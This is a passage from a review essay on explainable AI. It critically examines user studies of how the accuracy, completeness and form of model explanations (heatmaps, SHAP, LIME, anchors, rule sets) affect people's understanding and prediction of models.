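| Advice with right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

In the main task, people with right explanations did significantly better than people with wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues also report that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, and Baer and colleagues repeat this in their review of earlier work, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant (*p* = .085), and Spitzer and colleagues themselves state that the data do not support this hypothesis. The changes in the last column also imply that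 the group with right explanations scored almost 7 points higher in the first test, before anyone had seen an explanation, so most of the later 9-point gap was there from the start. People with right explanations improved by nearly the same amount as people who received advice alone.

A questionnaire in which participants described the three styles provides better evidence of lasting harm. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6 out of 100, significantly lower than the 62.4 scored by people who had received only advice. But the questionnaire measured what they had learnt about architecture. The researchers checked the explanations against the features of each style, not against what GPT-4o had relied on, so a correct description of Art Deco might still have been an inaccurate account of how GPT-4o recognised it.

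In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues found a similar loss of joint performance with logic puzzles. They gave 22 master's students 19 puzzles and a simulated chatbot that offered an answer and a reason for each. Thirteen answers were correct, but six of those came with a misleading reason. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong with the others. The correct answer was "flowers", because the rest were names of particular flowers, but the chatbot's reason was that the other words were colours.

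When the chatbot's answer was correct, students solved significantly fewer puzzles if its reason was misleading (*p* < .001), and the drop was larger among weaker solvers. Students' confidence did not differ significantly (*p* = .086), which Cabitza and colleagues take to mean that they did not notice anything wrong with the reasons. That is hard to accept, because the students lost points by rejecting correct answers, and the misleading reasons must have contributed. Confidence may well have fallen by too little for a study of 22 people to detect. The puzzles with misleading reasons may also have been harder, as the paper doesn't describe swapping the two kinds of reason between puzzles. Moreover, the chatbot was scripted, so it had no reasoning that an explanation could reflect accurately or inaccurately.

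### Truthful parts and missing parts

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) examined what people understood about a real system. They distinguished two qualities of an explanation. Soundness, which corresponds to explanation accuracy, is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. Presenting a complicated calculation as one simple rule makes an explanation less sound, while describing only half the steps makes it less complete.

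To recommend music, their system searched the records of about 200,000 people on Last.fm for listeners with similar tastes and picked artists those listeners liked. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by these artists, based on features such as tempo and loudness. The researchers gave four versions of the explanations, on paper, to 17 people with no background in computer science.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
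|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Examples of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | Examples of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with a single feature, trained to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes |

Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, said after each one why they thought the system had chosen it, and answered questions at the end. Kulesza and colleagues then scored each person's mental model, or internal picture of how the system works. They subtracted the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

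People who received explanations that were both sound and complete achieved three of the four highest scores, with a best score of 8.4. The cleanest test of accuracy compares them with the group whose explanations were equally complete but less sound. That group had the second-highest average, so lower soundness harmed people's understanding only somewhat. Sound but very incomplete explanations produced some of the worst mental models. Participants who saw the real trees also raised more questions and doubts, at 7.0 per person compared with 3.3 for the rest.

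Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, partly because fewer people understood how the system chose artists when explanations were sounder. However, everyone in the low-soundness group had highly complete explanations, while half of the people with high-soundness explanations had the least complete ones. The drop in understanding could therefore come from missing information rather than from soundness. Each group had four or five people, so even the comparison without this problem is only suggestive.

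Some participants noticed when an explanation was too simple. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from the low-soundness group, and one person in that group wondered why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness. This is encouraging, because readers who distrust an inaccurate explanation may avoid being misled by it. But these explanations were easy to doubt, because few people would believe that loudness alone determines which songs they like.

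### Explanations that match the outputs and name the wrong features

An inaccurate explanation is harder to detect if it matches what people hope is true. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built such explanations. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most often to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

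The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students had asked for. They produced three explanations of it, each a short set of if-then rules fitted to reproduce the model's outputs. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of these explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

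| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and failures to appear | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the features they wanted | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

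Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and 9.1% is probably one person out of 11. But the difference between about 10% and at least 70% is too large to dismiss. Most of the reasons students gave were also about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The students still drew the wrong conclusion, although the researchers had warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

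Lakkaraju and Bastani measured the quality of an explanation by its fidelity, which to them means how often it gives the same output as the model. On this measure, the explanation that included race and gender and the one that left them out differed by less than one percentage point. They also use a duplicated feature to prove that perfect agreement is compatible with naming the wrong feature. Suppose that people want a model to use *x*₁ and not *x*₂, but the two are always equal in the data. The model and the explanation are

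$$B(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model *B* uses only *x*₂ and the explanation *E* mentions only *x*₁, yet they give the same output in every case that occurs. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that the features need not be exact copies, as long as a simple set of rules can reconstruct the rejected features from the remaining ones. A researcher who reports only that the outputs agree has therefore not shown that the explanation is accurate about which features the model uses.

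The same weakness affects forward simulation. A student who memorised the most misleading set of rules could predict about 98% of the model's decisions on ordinary defendants and still wrongly believe that the model ignored race. Counterfactual simulation would reveal the mistake if the student had to predict the model's decision for the same defendant with a different race. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with the curves, where nine people predicted at least 80% of the classifications but described the wrong rule.

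Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust, not understanding, so their experiment doesn't directly show what the students believed about the model. But a student who accepts the model because race is missing from the rules has almost certainly misunderstood which features it uses. The researchers also let six other students explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them then trusted it. The group is tiny, but the approach makes sense because people can ask about the features that worry them instead of relying on someone else's choice of what to show.

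### Cause and effect

Baer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that accuracy affects understanding. They assigned people at random and changed only the position of the highlighted region, so the heatmaps very likely caused the drop in scores at 70% and 55%. The experiments with birds, buildings and puzzles show that wrong explanations can also lead to worse decisions, although some of that effect may come from how convincing the advice looked. None of the experiments establishes that making a fairly accurate explanation slightly more accurate helps anyone, which is what researchers assume when they rank methods by small differences in a computed score.

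They also leave open whether accuracy helps because it makes explanations more consistent, as Carvalho and colleagues argue. In the experiment with the curves, accuracy and consistency changed together. Accurate heatmaps always highlighted a peak for Class A and a valley for Class B. Shifted heatmaps highlighted part of the peak or valley plus a stretch of random walk, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, so explanations of the same class had less in common.

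A small change to the design could separate the effect of accuracy from that of consistency. If the researchers always shifted the region to the right by the same amount, the heatmaps would be just as inaccurate but much more consistent. People might then learn to look slightly to the left of the highlighted area. If their scores recovered, consistency would matter more than accuracy for predicting the model, and people could predict it well even from inaccurate heatmaps. If the scores stayed low, accuracy itself would matter. Comparing existing explanation methods can't separate these effects as cleanly, because their explanations also differ in how they look and how much they show.

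## Experiments that compare explanation methods with human readers

Experiments that vary only accuracy, like the one by Baer and colleagues, are rare. Most user studies compare existing methods, such as LIME and SHAP, to see which helps readers more. These studies show how the explanations people use in practice perform on real models.

### People's own attributions

Lundberg and Lee offered early support for the idea that mathematically sound explanations suit human readers. They described two tiny models to people recruited online and asked them to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. In one model, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the credit for a score of 2. In the other model, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group won $1 for each question its best scorer got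 right. Another 52 people divided the $5 among the men.

A fever adds 5 to the score of a healthy person but takes 3 off the score of someone with a cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. The cough has the same value. In the other example, the two better players split equally the $4 that either could have won alone, and the best player also gets the last dollar, so the men receive $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

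Two follow-up studies had similar results. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people saw a decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised the risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80. The most common answer split the 60-point increase equally between the symptoms, as SHAP does. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tested 33 people on four simple models. Their answers matched Shapley values but differed in several cases from the values given by Saabas, a rival method.

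These studies show that SHAP divides credit in a way that people find natural. The participants knew how the model worked and explained it themselves, without reading an explanation from SHAP or any other method. Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should match those given by people who understand the model. This is reasonable for a model with two inputs, but nobody understands a large network well enough to give such an explanation. Even for the tiny models, an equal split may reflect a habit of sharing things fairly as much as insight into the model. *AttributionLab* (2023) adds that agreement with human intuition can make a wrong attribution look correct.

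An explanation can also match people's intuitions without being useful to them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that SHAP's attributions mostly agreed with what people thought important, but that showing people the attributions had no significant effect on how well they did their task. The estimate was very imprecise, though, with a confidence interval ranging from SHAP halving the odds of success to more than doubling them.

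*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested people who read explanations from LIME or SHAP, and the better method depended on the question. People who read LIME explanations more often knew what the model would predict from the value of one feature, while those who read SHAP explanations did better with two features. The two groups did equally well at predicting the model's output for a whole case. Of the 22 people who used SHAP, 15 named the case's true label but failed to predict the model's output. These results give little support to Honegger's conclusion that people should generally find SHAP easier to understand.

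### Rules compared with weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measured how well people can predict a model after reading its explanations. An anchor is a rule that is nearly sufficient for a prediction, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier will call it positive". Formally, a rule *A* that applies to an input *x* is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = f(z)\}\bigr] \ge \tau$$

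Here, *z* is a random variation of the input to which the rule still applies. The researchers set τ to 0.95, so the prediction must stay the same for at least 95% of these variations. LIME gives each word a weight but doesn't indicate which other sentences the weights apply to. In one example, "not" had a positive weight in a sentence with "not bad", and a reader could wrongly expect it to have the same effect in "not good".

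The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. They predicted the outputs of models that estimated people's incomes, forecast whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answered questions about two pictures. The researchers told participants to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each cell in the table shows the share of answers that were correct, followed by the share of cases that participants answered.

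| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% / 79.6% | 68.3% / 89.2% | 100% / 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% / 63.5% | 98.1% / 55.4% | 97.8% / 24.6% |
| Questions about the first picture | 61.5% / 39.8% | 57.5% / 71.5% | 93.0% / 31.9% |
| Questions about the second picture | 68.4% / 30.8% | 76.3% / 54.2% | 98.9% / 27.3% |

People who saw anchors rarely made wrong predictions. They took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction, while people who saw LIME explanations took 9 to 29 seconds. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors are easier to understand.

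But people with anchors also answered far less often. Multiplying how often people answered by how often they were right when they did gives the approximate share of all cases they predicted correctly. For incomes, this is 61% with LIME but only 43% with anchors, no better than with no explanation. LIME scores higher on all four tasks, and still does after a second explanation on the two tasks where people saw one. People therefore seem to have learned more from anchors about when not to guess than about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that someone who is often confident and wrong can hardly claim to understand a model. This makes sense where a wrong prediction would do harm, but a test that required an answer every time could have ranked the methods differently.

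### Which explanations improve simulation?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer every time and fixed several other problems with earlier tests. In forward simulation, people predicted the model's output on different cases from the ones they saw explained, so an explanation could not give away the answer. Everyone made predictions before and after seeing explanations, which provided a baseline. Hase and Bansal also balanced correct and incorrect model predictions, so people could not do well just by working out the true answer.

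One study tested 32 students on two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers used LIME, anchors and three explanation methods of their own. The prototype method uses a separate network that classifies each input by its most similar stored example, and shows that example to the reader. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the prediction. The third method combines the other four.

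The table shows how many percentage points people gained or lost after seeing explanations. It groups the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
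| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's gain on incomes (*p* = .014) and the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation (*p* = .032). Neither gain is certain, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one significant result on average even if no explanation helped. The experiment also does not show that the other methods fail, because most of the estimates were positive and the margins of error were wide, at about 8 to 13 points.

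An accurate explanation can leave people without the information they need to predict a model's output, as one film review shows. The review described a film as "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model rated it positive. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. The anchor, a rule that explained the original rating, was based only on the word "bittersweet". Even if this rule is perfectly accurate, it doesn't apply to a review without that word, so it couldn't help people predict the new rating. Only 7 of the 13 answers from people who had seen some kind of explanation were correct.

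Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. The ratings did not predict whether people would correctly predict the model's output for the changed version. For film reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. On incomes, the combined explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved people's predictions by only 0.3 points. Similarly, in *Anchors*, two of the 26 students expected to predict more precisely with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

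*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design to study explanations that language models write about themselves, with predictions made before and after the explanations.

### Do scores for heatmaps predict how well people do?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, two attribution methods for image networks. Others saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, which a separate network had produced without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of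 these because the researchers had altered the photos to fool the classifier.

| Explanation | Correct judgements, general photos | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap made without the classifier is the most informative comparison, because it can be accurate about the classifier only by chance. If heatmaps helped people with this task by being accurate, this one should have done worse than the others. On general photos, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly, and on dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with the heatmap that ignored the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest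 by how often each kind occurs, all three heatmaps improved people's judgements of general photos. They may have done so by drawing attention to the main object rather than by revealing how the classifier worked.

They also compared people's performance with three scores for how well the heatmaps overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so the scores were poor predictors of whether a heatmap would help. Because these scores measure plausibility, this result doesn't show whether accuracy matters.

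Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a deletion score, which at least tries to measure accuracy. In three short sessions, participants saw photos with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and then predicted its output for new photos without any heatmap. The study involved 1,150 people and three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass
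- telling two families of leaves apart, which laypeople can't easily do by eye
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, which the classifier often confused

The researchers divided people's scores by the scores of a group that saw no heatmaps and combined the sessions into one number. A result above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
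| Occlusion (covers parts of the photo) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a model's output. With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 84% of the time in the last session, compared with 63% without heatmaps. But methods with better deletion scores did not produce more useful heatmaps, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on such scores may make explanations less useful. Their data are too limited to support this, since they compared only six methods per task and deletion scores are an unreliable measure of accuracy. The result is better evidence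 against using deletion scores in place of tests with human readers than against the value of accurate explanations.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a misleading explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. People who saw the heatmap made without the classifier did slightly worse on dogs and foxes than people who saw no heatmap, but slightly better on leaves.

For the foxes, no method helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for. A reader who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether its width or its pointed tip influenced the model. They found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which supports this view. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants may have had the same difficulty.

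Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three ways of evaluating heatmaps in one experiment. They showed 166 people heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that passes only positive values back through the network. They asked participants how much they trusted the classifier and how satisfied they were with the heatmaps, and tested how well participants could estimate how often the classifier was right. They also computed scores for accuracy, stability, complexity and overlap.

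The three evaluations gave different results. People trusted and liked the methods about equally, Grad-CAM helped them most in the test, and Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores. Some scores correlated with performance, but often in the opposite direction than expected. Three methods are too few to establish how scores and understanding relate in general. Kares and colleagues had expected people to prefer more stable heatmaps, much as Carvalho and colleagues' argument implies, but the experiment did not clearly support this.

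### Methods differ in more than accuracy

People may do better with one explanation method than another for reasons other than accuracy. Grad-CAM covers a photo with a few large patches of colour, LIME cuts out whole sections, and Guided Backpropagation traces edges. Colin and colleagues measured the complexity of the heatmaps by compressing them as JPEG files. In the task with huskies and wolves, simpler heatmaps were strongly associated with better predictions. Grad-CAM may therefore have helped because people could take it in quickly, whether or not it was more accurate than the others. Anchors and LIME also differ in form. The researchers limited both to five terms, but only LIME required people to add up weights.

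The number of features also affects how easily people can use an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP and Integrated Gradients in a pilot study but dropped them because the heatmaps were too noisy for people to use. Excluding noisy methods makes sense if the goal is to find a useful explanation, but it also removes cases where an accurate explanation may be hard to read.

Another problem is that people can often solve image tasks just by recognising the object. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a method that highlights simple geometric shapes, and reports a test with 43 people. They saw only the parts of a photo that an explanation had highlighted, and named the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for image regions. The paper calls this forward simulation, but people could recognise a dog from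 its visible parts without considering the classifier, so an explanation that always showed the whole dog would do very well. People preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials although they were slightly more accurate with Grad-CAM, so preference and performance differed here too.

Tests can avoid this problem by including enough cases in which the model is wrong. In Hase and Bansal's tests and two of Colin and colleagues' tasks, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so someone who always gave the true answer would match the model only half the time. These tests therefore give better evidence of whether explanations help people understand a model, and they found benefits for some methods and tasks but not others.

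Like Colin and colleagues, Kares and colleagues (2025) found that computed scores are poor substitutes for tests with readers. But the image networks in the older studies are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how well the rankings of individual methods apply to today's models.

### How people misread accurate explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if people read it correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by showing 50 people sentences from online reviews with words highlighted in shades of red, where a darker red meant that a word was more important to the model. People then rated how important one of the words was to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so only a word's colour should have affected its rating.

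Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words had larger coloured boxes. Ratings were lower in longer sentences. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed up what mattered to the model with what would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

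The effect of word length appeared again in a study with German sentences and in another with Integrated Gradients attributions. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also found it with SHAP values and texts from Wikipedia. The effects of sentence length and word meaning were less consistent across Schuff and colleagues' studies. Showing importance as bars instead of coloured boxes removed the effect of word length, so some of the distortion is easy to fix.

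People also judged colours relative to one another. They rated the same shade lower if other words in the sentence were darker. This complicates the argument that consistent explanations are easier to understand, because even if a method gives a word the same attribution in two sentences, readers may think it mattered more in one of them.

### What readers already know

Readers also bring knowledge of the task to an explanation. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might understand: what the model will predict, what the correct answer is, and when the model is wrong. They then prove two theorems about explanations computed from the model alone.

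1. If people can't see the model's prediction, an explanation can help them work it out, even if they have no intuitions about the task.
2. If people can see the prediction but have no intuitions about the task, an explanation can't help them find the correct answer or recognise the model's mistakes.

The second theorem holds because such an explanation contains no information about the correct answer that isn't already in the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the best answer the model can provide. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than accept the prediction.

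They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category. The alien can't tell whether the association makes sense, but a human reader can, so an accurate explanation of the newsgroup classifier exposes its flaw.

The theorems help explain some of the mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a classifier's mistakes, but most laypeople know too little about dog breeds to tell whether a highlighted patch of fur supports the label. Accurate heatmaps might still have helped them predict the classifier's output, but the study didn't test that. The first theorem shows only that an explanation can help a perfectly rational reader, so we can't use it to predict how much real people will learn.

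In experiments where the researchers controlled the explanations, people agreed with the model more often when they could not use their intuitions. They also agreed more when an explanation matched their intuitions. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't test the theorems directly. The results do suggest that people treat a plausible explanation as evidence that the prediction is correct.

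### Generalising from a few explanations

People usually want to understand more than one prediction, so they look at a few explanations and draw conclusions about how the model behaves in general. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) treat understandability as separate from correctness because even correct explanations can lead people to false conclusions.

In their example, a language model judges whether film reviews are positive. For one review, SHAP gives the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 and the word "for" almost zero. A reader might conclude that very positive words always contribute strongly and that common words like "for" hardly matter. To check such a conclusion, Zhou and colleagues turn it into a rule with two parts, the words it covers and the range in which their attributions should fall. They then score the rule on three measures:

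- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is how often the attributions of those words fall within the range.
- Sharpness is roughly the probability that the attribution of a random word falls outside the range, so a narrow and specific rule scores higher.

The rule about positive words covers those more positive than "memorable", which make up 1.6% of all words.

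| Predicted attribution | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The specific rule is almost always wrong. Widening the range makes it mostly right, but then it means only that very positive words rarely have a negative effect. The conclusion about common words is also unreliable, since over a third of them had attributions below −0.05 or above 0.05.

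Zhou and colleagues did not test whether readers draw these conclusions, and a careful reader would look at more than one review. But the example shows a gap in the argument that accurate explanations are consistent and therefore easy to understand. SHAP satisfies Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom, which compares the attributions of two models for the same input. The axiom doesn't guarantee that similar words have similar attributions within one model, which a reader needs in order to generalise from "memorable" to "charming". If the model's use of a word depends on the rest of the sentence, accurate attributions for that word have to vary with the sentence.

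## Whether accuracy, understandability and reading time compete

An accurate explanation of a complicated model may need a lot of detail, which takes time to read and may make the explanation harder to understand. When Carvalho and colleagues introduce the three goals in their survey, they credit Rüping with the view that there is usually a trade-off, for example that "the more accurate an explanation is, the less understandable it becomes". But later in the survey, they argue that accuracy makes explanations consistent and so easier to understand.

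Rüping described accuracy and interpretability as often conflicting, but used "accuracy" to mean how well a model fits the data. The question in 2006 was how much predictive accuracy one loses by choosing a simpler model. Carvalho and colleagues apply this trade-off to explanations without new evidence. Both of their statements can still be true, because there are two ways to make an explanation more accurate.

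### Correcting an explanation or adding to it

One way to make an explanation more accurate is to correct it without making it longer. If the table for the house attributes 80,000 to location and the true figure is 60,000, replacing the number doesn't make the table longer or harder to read. Baer and colleagues similarly moved the highlighted region of a heatmap without enlarging it, and people learnt more from the accurate version. The other way is to add detail, such as more features, conditions or exceptions.

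Suppose a lender can explain its model with 1, 3 or 10 features. In this invented example, explanations with more features match the model's decisions more often, but readers make more mistakes when applying them.

| Features in the explanation | Explanation matches the model | Readers apply it correctly | Readers reach the model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| 3 | 92% | 95% | 87% |
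| 10 | 99% | 70% | 69% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. This assumes that readers make mistakes equally often whether or not the explanation is right, and that two errors never cancel out. With only two possible decisions, two errors would cancel out, but accounting for this adds less than half a percentage point to each result.

Going from one feature to three helps readers reach the model's decision, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra mistakes they make in applying the explanation. Going from three to ten makes the explanation more accurate still, but readers then reach the model's decision less often than with a single feature. They would have to apply the ten-feature explanation correctly 88% of the time to do as well as with three features. Raising accuracy without changing anything else would help. If a better method raised the three-feature explanation's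 match with the model from 92% to 96%, readers would reach the model's decision 91% of the time.

The claim that accuracy aids understanding is most plausible when explanations are the same length. The trade-off appears when accuracy comes from added detail. The best length depends on how quickly readers' performance falls as explanations get longer, which only experiments can show.

### What detail costs the reader

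Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much harder several kinds of detail make an explanation to use in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of if-then rules for a fictional system that recommended either meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend either spices or vegetables and grains if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. With the rules in front of them, people answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

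The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each recommendation from 2 to 5. In other experiments, they varied how often the same conditions appeared and how many new concepts the rules introduced. A concept is a combination of conditions that readers have to work out before they can apply a rule. The researchers either named and defined each concept separately or wrote it out in full wherever a rule used it.

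| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer, medicines | Extra time per answer, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming and defining the concepts separately | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

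New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings, as did defining them separately. After correcting for the number of tests, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicines. (Lage and colleagues write that they were significant only for meals, but their *p*-values indicate the opposite.) The effect of repeated conditions was not significant in either setting.

One new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, so counting features or lines is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to read. In five of the six experiments, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would make a difference than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes.

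None of the changes to the rules significantly affected how often people were right, whereas in the invented example correct use falls from 95% to 70%. However, Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They also excluded most of the 900 people they recruited, mainly for failing the practice questions, and analysed the remaining 367, who could handle the rules and were willing to take the time. If the lender's customers were equally patient and still applied ten features correctly 95% of the time, they would reach the model's decision in 94% of cases, and the longest explanation would be the best. Whether accuracy and understandability compete can therefore depend on how much time people are willing to spend reading.

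Because the rules always described the fictional system completely and correctly, the experiment measured the difficulty that detail adds for readers but not its benefits. It also did not test explanations much longer than ten lines.

Abdul and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), tried to control both the accuracy of an explanation and the mental effort of reading it. Their explanations were charts of how a model responds to each feature, and they estimated the effort from the number of visual pieces a reader has to take in. They checked these estimates against reading times. By combining detailed curves with simpler straight lines, they could reduce effort without losing accuracy, or gain accuracy without adding effort. This is possible whenever an explanation includes detail on features where it makes little difference, and accuracy and effort strictly trade off only once no such detail is left.

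A shorter explanation is not always easier to understand. Rüping cites a report that experts found short decision trees "unnatural" and complained that the trees did not "tell enough", although the trees made better predictions than the experts did. Experts may need the steps that connect a rule to what they already know, and removing those steps saves reading time without helping them understand.

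### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

In the invented example, even ten features don't reproduce the model perfectly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is unavoidable when the explanation is a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original, so if people keep the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argues that if the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't trust it, because they don't know which cases those are.

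Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the first part of this argument into a theorem. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that computes a given function. For a model *f* and an explanation *g*,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If *g* and *f* agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. But then the shortest program for *f* could not be longer than the one for *g*.

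The theorem is correct but implies less about neural networks than it may seem to, because *K* measures the complexity of the function a network computes, which can be far simpler than the network itself. Suppose a lender trains a network with a million weights, and it learns to approve exactly those applicants who earn more than 50,000. A one-line program can compute this function, so a one-line explanation can be perfectly accurate. The theorem rules out short, perfectly accurate explanations only for functions that have no short description. There is no general way to identify those functions, because no program can compute *K* for every function.

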